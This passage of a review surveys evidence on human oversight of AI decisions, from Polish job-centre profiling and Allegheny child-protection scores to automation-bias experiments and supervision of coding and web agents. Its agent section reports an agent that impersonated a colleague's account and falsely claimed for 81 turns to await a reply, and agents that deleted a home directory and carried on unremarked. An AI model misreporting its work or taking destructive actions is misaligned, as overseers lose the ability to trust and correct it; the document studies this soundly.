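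Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One had understood the assignment but said that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". Others looked for better ways to choose what to check, such as picking answers with zero or full marks, or students who would fail because of a harsh mark. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors.

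Two groups responded by designing a screen with no accept or reject button for individual tests, to avoid encouraging people to grade them all. The workshops studied how people approached the work, not how well they did it, so they cannot show whether such a screen would help anyone catch more errors. They do suggest that an assessor could ask whether the supervisor has a method for choosing what to check, and whether it leads her to the likely errors.

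Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents at work. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place in July and August 2025. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight for them, and grouped the answers into themes.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because the pieces were small. They mostly described reviewing the work afterwards, more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

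Developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and admitted that he could not judge it.

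For each shortcut, a tester could plant an error that it would miss, such as code that departs from a sound plan or faulty code that passes every test. The interviews also show that a benchmark limited to final review would give a developer no credit for the list of protected files that prevented an accident.

Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on what developers said they did, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers were experienced, heavy users with generous resources, so the sample cannot show how common the shortcuts are among developers in general. People who give agents longer tasks may also supervise them differently.

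### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Interviews and observation take time, whereas an office's logs accumulate by themselves. The Polish case shows how much a log can leave out.

In 2014 Polish job centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It scored 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and the person's main obstacle to finding work. The clerk had to choose that obstacle from a list of 22. The clerk could then accept or change the result. According to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results.

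The system no longer exists. Poland's state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

The override rate alone doesn't prove that clerks rubber-stamped the results, because if the software had been right 99% of the time, clerks who made no mistakes would have produced the same rate. Accounts of the work are better evidence. Clerks lacked time to consider each decision and feared trouble if a supervisor later questioned a change. EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work,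 which makes it hard to believe that staff accepted 99% of the results because they found them convincing.

The log may also have missed some disagreement. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by a Berlin research institute, describes three ways of using the tool. For many clerks the computer decided. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who chose the interview answers that would yield a particular profile would appear in the log as having accepted the computer's decision. (The same researcher, Jędrzej Niklas, wrote this article and the one for AlgorithmWatch, so they are not independent accounts.)

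Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) support this account with interviews, documents and statistics in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*. They found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it without correcting it. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so an override rate combines the effects of all four.

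### Accurate software or inattentive reviewers?

To find out why its override rate is low, an office needs a second decision on some of the cases in which staff accepted the recommendation. Experienced caseworkers would decide a random sample of these cases again without seeing the first result. If they found no errors in 300 cases, the office could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted recommendations were wrong. If they found 15 errors, the office would estimate that about one in 20 accepted recommendations was wrong.

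Comparing offices also helps. If two offices use the same software on similar claims, and one overrides 6% of recommendations while the other overrides none, the software's accuracy cannot explain the difference. A log of opened documents would show whether each reviewer had looked at the evidence.

If a sample of files contains no errors, the software worked correctly on those files, but the reviewer may not have read them. A reviewer who approves files unread does no visible harm until an update introduces a fault. Only wrong recommendations can reveal that she isn't reading the files, whether testers plant them or they occur by accident.

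Such an accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child-protection hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 according to the risk to the children. Staff decide whether to send the call for investigation. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the tool flags the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time a technical fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

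*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. When the tool flagged a call as mandatory to investigate, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time when the flag was a mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30% of the rest.

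The investigators' later findings support the workers' judgement. In that range, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody investigated the calls that workers closed, so the records cannot show how many children in danger the workers missed.

The workers still sent most of the wrongly flagged calls for investigation, although some may have deserved it for other reasons. The corrected score is a weaker standard than a biopsy or a verified payslip, since it is only a prediction and some of the differences arose because information about a family changed later.

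De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could compensate for the fault because they still had access to the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Both advantages could disappear. A new employee who has always worked with a score may not know how to read the underlying records.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran an earlier analysis with updated county data and again found that the Allegheny tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomised, by family, whether workers could see an algorithm's score. Harm to children and racial disparities both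 fell when workers could see the score. This is good evidence that a tool can improve workers' decisions, but the experiment did not measure how much better or worse those decisions were than the tool's alone would have been.

### Review times, escalations and appeals

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had flagged claims in which the treatment was not on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment and denied no one care because it took place after treatment. Patients sued the company later that year.

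Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not consider each case. It does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

Long review times are much weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. A better sign is whether review time varies with the amount of work. A caseworker who reads her files should spend longer on a 40-page file than on a two-page one. If she spends 20 seconds on each, she probably isn't reading them.

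Escalations, where a supervisor passes a case to someone more senior, are harder to interpret. A supervisor might escalate often because she is careful or because she doesn't know the rules, and she might never escalate because she has learned that nobody replies. The log should therefore record who answered, how soon, and whether the decision changed. In Allegheny, staff needed approval from someone more senior to close a call the tool had flagged, and they still closed a third of those calls. This suggests that staff could still disagree with the tool under the approval rule.

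Appeals provide an independent judgement, but only on cases that somebody chose to contest. When a family wins its appeal, it exposes an error that Nadia missed or made. Appeals miss errors affecting families who are too ill or too discouraged to contest them, and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment. In Poland, AlgorithmWatch notes, the profiling law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision, so a low number of appeals would have shown very little about errors. An office can use successful appeals to learn what kinds of error get through, but it needs the random sample to estimate how many do.

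### Explaining a bad number, and agreeing on the explanation

A low hit rate can have different causes that need different remedies. More training might have helped Polish clerks who did not know when to override, but not those whose managers prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume. A planted-error test would have shown a low hit rate in both countries. The office could have learned only from interviews and internal documents whether to change the training or the targets.

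An explanation from an interview is still a hypothesis. If Nadia says she misses failed transfers because the transfer log is on another screen, the office can move the log to her main screen and repeat the test with new files. If her hit rate does not rise, something else must be causing the misses.

Assessors may also disagree about what they saw. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first differed on whether the developers' shortcuts were risky or a sensible way of coping, and resolved this by returning to the transcripts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, two researchers analysed the workshops they had led, and a third, who had led none, analysed all of them independently. Discussing differences of interpretation suits research meant to find new themes. If a supervisor's job or a product's approval depends on the result, assessors should also score the same material separately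 and keep their original scores, so that others can check how closely they agreed.

Suppose two assessors rate 100 recordings on the four-level rubric, and each gives every score 25 times. They agree on 60 recordings. By chance they would agree on 25, so Cohen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.47. But this calculation treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as no less serious than one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

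Weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two scores ÷ average gap expected by chance)

Here the gap expected by chance is 1.25 points. If the assessors differ by one point on each of the other 40 recordings, the average gap is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.68. If they differ by three points instead, the average gap is 1.2 and weighted kappa is 0.04. Ordinary kappa is 0.47 in both cases.

When assessors often disagree, the office can rewrite the vague levels of the rubric, train the assessors on recordings with agreed scores, and test their agreement again on new recordings. Good agreement does not prove that the scores are right, because a caseworker who talks confidently may impress both assessors. The office should therefore check whether caseworkers who score well on the rubric also catch more planted errors.

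## How well do people catch AI errors in controlled experiments?

In most controlled experiments, people who review AI recommendations miss many of the wrong ones and reject some of the right ones. Whether their review still improves the result depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks as different as classifying images and writing code by using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

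Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is a good reason to give staff an AI tool. But the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines two opposite patterns. The pair outperformed the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They were right about which hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

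Results varied widely between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble ordinary work. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the findings are weak evidence about other ways to divide the work. All the experiments predate mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so more workplaces probably now resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

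Later reviews in medicine found similar results. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected, according to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is more positive, since most of its 140 studies reported benefits. But researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

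### When the advice is wrong

Final accuracy doesn't show how people respond when the AI makes a mistake. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers supplied the suggestions and made them wrong more often than a good commercial product's would be, so the figures may not apply in a clinic.

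Other doctors give the AI too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar's team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave a high probability to every severe case, but its help only slightly reduced the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate, which was 20.6% without it.

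The same people can both accept wrong AI recommendations and override right ones. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode 30.5% of its recommendations. This 30.5% consisted of 20.8 percentage points of right recommendations and 9.7 of wrong ones. Participants therefore overrode about 39% of the wrong recommendations (the hit rate) and about 28% of the right ones (the false-override rate). Their final accuracy was at most 64%, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

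### An AI that gets worse

Supervisors may also have to notice when a system they have learned to trust becomes unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports the November 2026 heart-sound trial, which tested this. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, but this drop does not isolate the effect of reliability because, as Neely explains, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block.

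The start and end of the trial support different conclusions. At the start, the physicians would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer, so their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about nine percentage points. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and physicians could be right only by rejecting it, so the 58% is roughly the share of errors they caught. That is a poor result against a system that is always wrong, but far better than the zero the AI would have scored unsupervised.

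According to Neely, the researchers call their results initial evidence and favour organisation-level controls, which can monitor patterns over thousands of decisions. He adds that the failure in the trial was far more abrupt than most failures in practice. A slow decline might be harder to notice, but it would give people more time.

### Doctors who follow a meaningless label

While a caseworker can check a recommendation against a payslip, a doctor may have to see what happens to her patients to learn whether an AI correctly predicted who would respond to a drug. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from these outcomes.

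The researchers recruited 120 physicians online and excluded 15 who failed attention checks, which left 105. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

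The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others.

When physicians followed the labels, the labels appeared to be correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would recover, only because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups using only the patients she had treated. A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed this source of confusion by using a drug that had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and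 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero for both.

The physicians had no knowledge of the disease to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may therefore have been sensible. The experiments also had no comparison group whose labels came from a human expert, so they cannot show how much the mention of AI mattered. It may have mattered little, because members of the public behaved similarly in an earlier version that did not stress AI. In the first experiment, physicians who called the AI reliable were no more likely to follow its labels than those who did not, which is another reason to doubt what people report about their trust in questionnaires.

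### Discrimination in hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The researchers first paid 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers under a time limit and to decide how much of a profit to return to a lender. They used the results to measure how productive and trustworthy each "applicant" was.

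The team used these records to build two kinds of AI. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

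The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as readily as other users followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no gender preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

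The professionals in the experiment often departed from the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. An auditor who saw only how often they disagreed with the AI would have concluded that they were using independent judgement, and would have missed the discrimination they failed to prevent.

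The experiment paid participants for picking productive or trustworthy applicants but not for being fair, so it shows what happens when preventing discrimination is not clearly part of the job. This may be realistic, since in follow-up interviews 13 of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express a wish to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

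### Which remedies help?

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. In the experiment, 72 physicians received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a language model. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two nudges (cues that steer attention without restricting choices). The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and the second was a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models.

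Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the cues. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be quite small. The score rates reasoning rather than the share of errors caught, so the difference does not show how many more of the three errors the physicians with the cues caught.

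The traffic light does part of the physician's supervisory work, because the other models look for the error and the physician responds to their result. If all the models are prone to the same error, the light will be green when it should be red. A hospital that adopted this approach would need to test its physicians both when the light is right and when it is wrong.

General warnings have worked less well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The warning about discrimination did not make the European professionals less likely to follow the generic AI. A general warning may change how readily people accept AI outputs without helping them tell which ones are wrong, whereas a warning about a particular case might help them do so.

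Explanations made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations can make people accept more wrong recommendations. But in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In the benefits office, a link to the payslip line behind a refusal would probably help more than a paragraph of reasons.

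More elaborate displays can also make people agree with the AI more often without much improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants accepted 67.8% of right recommendations with one interface and 77.4% with a richer one, but their hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations they rejected, fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates was about 0.31 with the first interface and 0.38 with the richer one, so most of the difference was a greater willingness to accept the AI's recommendations.

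The evidence conflicts most over asking people to form a view before they see the AI's answer. This is called cognitive forcing, a term that can also cover other ways of interrupting automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. It also reports that three forcing methods failed in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

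The whole trial had 48 physicians, so part of that gap could be chance. The mismatched cues may also have led them to a wrong first judgement, which they then kept. Forming a view first can protect people from bad advice only if their own judgement is good, so an office should measure how well its staff do unaided before it adopts the method.

There is less evidence on training. The trial by Qazi and colleagues required all participants to have at least ten hours of instruction in using language models, according to its registration on ClinicalTrialsFinder, so it could not measure the effect of that instruction. In DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Vinas recommends training in critical thinking because it has reduced false beliefs about cause and effect, but her own experiments did not test it. The clearest gain so far was among intelligence analysts,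 who became better at recognising AI-generated images, but that is a narrower skill than reviewing recommendations.

Feedback may be more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, pairs tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions that had both, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

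The physicians in the invented-disease experiment received feedback after every patient and still did not learn. They could infer little from a recovery, because some patients recover without the drug. A participant who is told the right answer, by contrast, knows immediately whether the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Even clear feedback may not be enough. An article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

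### Can a human corrector make a better AI worse?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA, that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it does better than the two together, so a physician who steps in to correct it is likely to make its performance worse. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose their skills.

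*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) sets out the evidence cited by Emanuel and colleagues, including the Vaccaro meta-analysis. In one cited study, a model named the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians scored 15.9% on 302 of those cases. Emanuel and colleagues partly blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that language models still behave unpredictably in some adversarial tests. Two of Emanuel's coauthors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

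The argument is strong on accuracy. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right, which becomes harder as the AI makes fewer errors. Critics of the argument question whether average accuracy on familiar cases is the right thing to measure.

Human review can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy, because rare errors can be severe. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Nine do one unit of harm each and the tenth does 100, for a total of 109. A physician catches half of the errors, whatever their severity, and adds 20 minor errors of her own. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%, but expected harm falls from 109 units to 74.5. If just one of her 20 errors were as severe as the AI's worst, expected harm would instead rise to 173.5. Severity can therefore justify a human corrector only if she rarely makes severe errors herself,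 and an experiment that scores every error equally cannot measure how often she does.

Conditions can also change: a hospital may start to treat different patients, or an update may introduce a fault. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians were about 9 points less accurate than the AI when it worked and about 58 points more accurate when it failed completely. They would therefore raise average accuracy if the AI were in this failed state for more than about 13% of cases. Total failure for that long should be rare, and automatic monitoring might detect it sooner than physicians would. But the calculation counts every error equally, and a hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy while the AI works in exchange for protection when it fails badly.

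The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining the judgements of several people and several AIs produced the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AIs make different kinds of mistakes. This study also used written cases, not patients. It is evidence against removing people altogether, but it offers little support for the usual arrangement, in which one physician checks the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

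The remaining reply is about accountability. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. The medical information service epocrates notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. These are reasons to have someone answer for a decision, but they don't show that this person catches errors. If she can't, Green's worry about shifting blame onto people with little power applies to her too.

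### Where a pass mark could be set

Several of these experiments allow a rough comparison of hit rates.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, least experienced radiologists | 30% | 20% |
| Mammograms, most experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 25% | 39% |
| Heart sounds, final block | 100% | 58% |

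The average participant in every row would fail a rule that required supervisors to find 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%. That alone doesn't make the rule too strict. If the benefits office lowered the mark to 40% because that is what people usually manage, it would certify reviewers who miss most errors. The office should base the mark on how much harm it can accept. If its caseworkers cannot reach that mark, it has to improve the software, the screen or the working conditions, or stop relying on their review as a safeguard.

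No single hit rate could be the pass mark for every job, because some errors are easier to see or more harmful than others. The radiologists' results also show that a provider who tests only experts may learn little about the junior staff who will do the work.

Scoring the AI alone would not be enough either. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated clinicians who use an AI's advice. Experienced staff on simple cases were the group least inclined to defer to the AI. If they were right only 70% of the time or less by themselves, no level of AI accuracy could bring the team's error rate below 10%. This result comes from a model, not an experiment, but it would arise because people who often overrule an excellent AI replace its right answers with their own errors.

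A sound acceptance criterion would therefore limit false overrides as well as missed errors, and would compare the harm with and without the supervisor. It would also require separate results for normal operation and for a simulated fault, because an average of the two would depend mostly on how many faulty cases the tester included. The heart-sound physicians would have failed a comparison with the AI alone in normal operation but easily passed it during a simulated fault.

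## Can people supervise AI agents, or systems that know more than they do?

In most experiments on supervision, people have judged one output at a time, such as a diagnosis or a choice between two applicants. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it delivers anything, and its supervisor may know less about the task than it does. Both differences make supervision harder to carry out and to measure.

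### An action, a plan or a result

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear old files out of a project. The agent proposes a plan, runs 60 commands and hands back the project with a summary. The plan may be wrong even if every command follows it, perhaps because it treats last year's invoices as old files. Or the plan may be sound, but one command may delete the wrong folder. Or the plan and the commands may look reasonable, but the finished project may lack a file that another program needs.

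The tester therefore has to decide what counts as one error. If the developer approves the bad plan, he will probably approve the 60 commands that follow from it. Counting 60 misses would make his hit rate depend on how many commands the agent needed. It makes more sense to count one error and record whether he stopped it before it did harm, and at which stage.

Errors often begin long before anyone can see their effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents share the work. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. They also describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody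 else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An attentive supervisor might have acted on it. But an AI model labelled the runs, and in 37 of 88 runs it placed the start of the error earlier than the step human annotators had called decisive. A tester who wants to time a supervisor's reaction from the first sign of trouble will face the same disagreement about when the error began.

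Someone who approves commands one at a time may also be unable to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one case, the agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed the harm at once, but people seldom report damage they haven't noticed, so the reports cannot show how much goes unnoticed.

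Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so that the user judges the effects rather than the commands. It also lets the agent inspect and undo its own changes. Agents reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's review, which helps only if the user notices the side effects.

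### Errors that pass every check

*Looks Fine to Me* measured how often people spot an agent's mistake when nothing draws attention to it. In the main experiment, 36 people who knew basic Python each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly wrong in two and silently wrong in two. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their work. The silently wrong code passed these checks, while the visibly wrong code failed them and produced a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

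In one task, the program had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the task's example might not have exposed the fault. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome. They readily identified the visible errors, but that is weak evidence of vigilance, because the checks flagged them and participants could not move on until the code passed. The study reports no false-override rate, so d′ cannot be calculated from its results.

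The researchers separated three things that people often confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error. Confidence was a poor guide to effective oversight. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Visible activity was not a much better guide, as this breakdown of the 71 cases shows.

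| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Understood what that evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the error by this route | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two by inspecting the code or through more general checks.) The largest drop-off was between running some check and running the right one. An auditor who saw only that participants ran extra tests would have credited nearly all of them with supervising. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

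Success ranged from 1 of 12 participants on one silent error to 9 of 12 on another, so the 39% depends heavily on which six errors the researchers chose. Task order may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect is tentative. If it is real, a benchmark designer who puts an obvious error just before a subtle one will overstate the supervisor's usual performance.

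Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. They did not check more often in the later tasks, but more of them recognised the error. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, so an employer could not safely treat experience with agents as proof of skill in supervising them.

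### A faster display that exposed no more errors

If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design such a display in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web on a user's behalf and shows a log of its steps, with screenshots.

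The first study examined how people used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. People also changed their minds about what they wanted. One participant who received five of six recipes decided that five was "probably good enough", which would count as a missed error if scored against a fixed answer key.

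The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations suggest that the format contributed. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but can hide a mistake within a step.

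For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the old one for the rest.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
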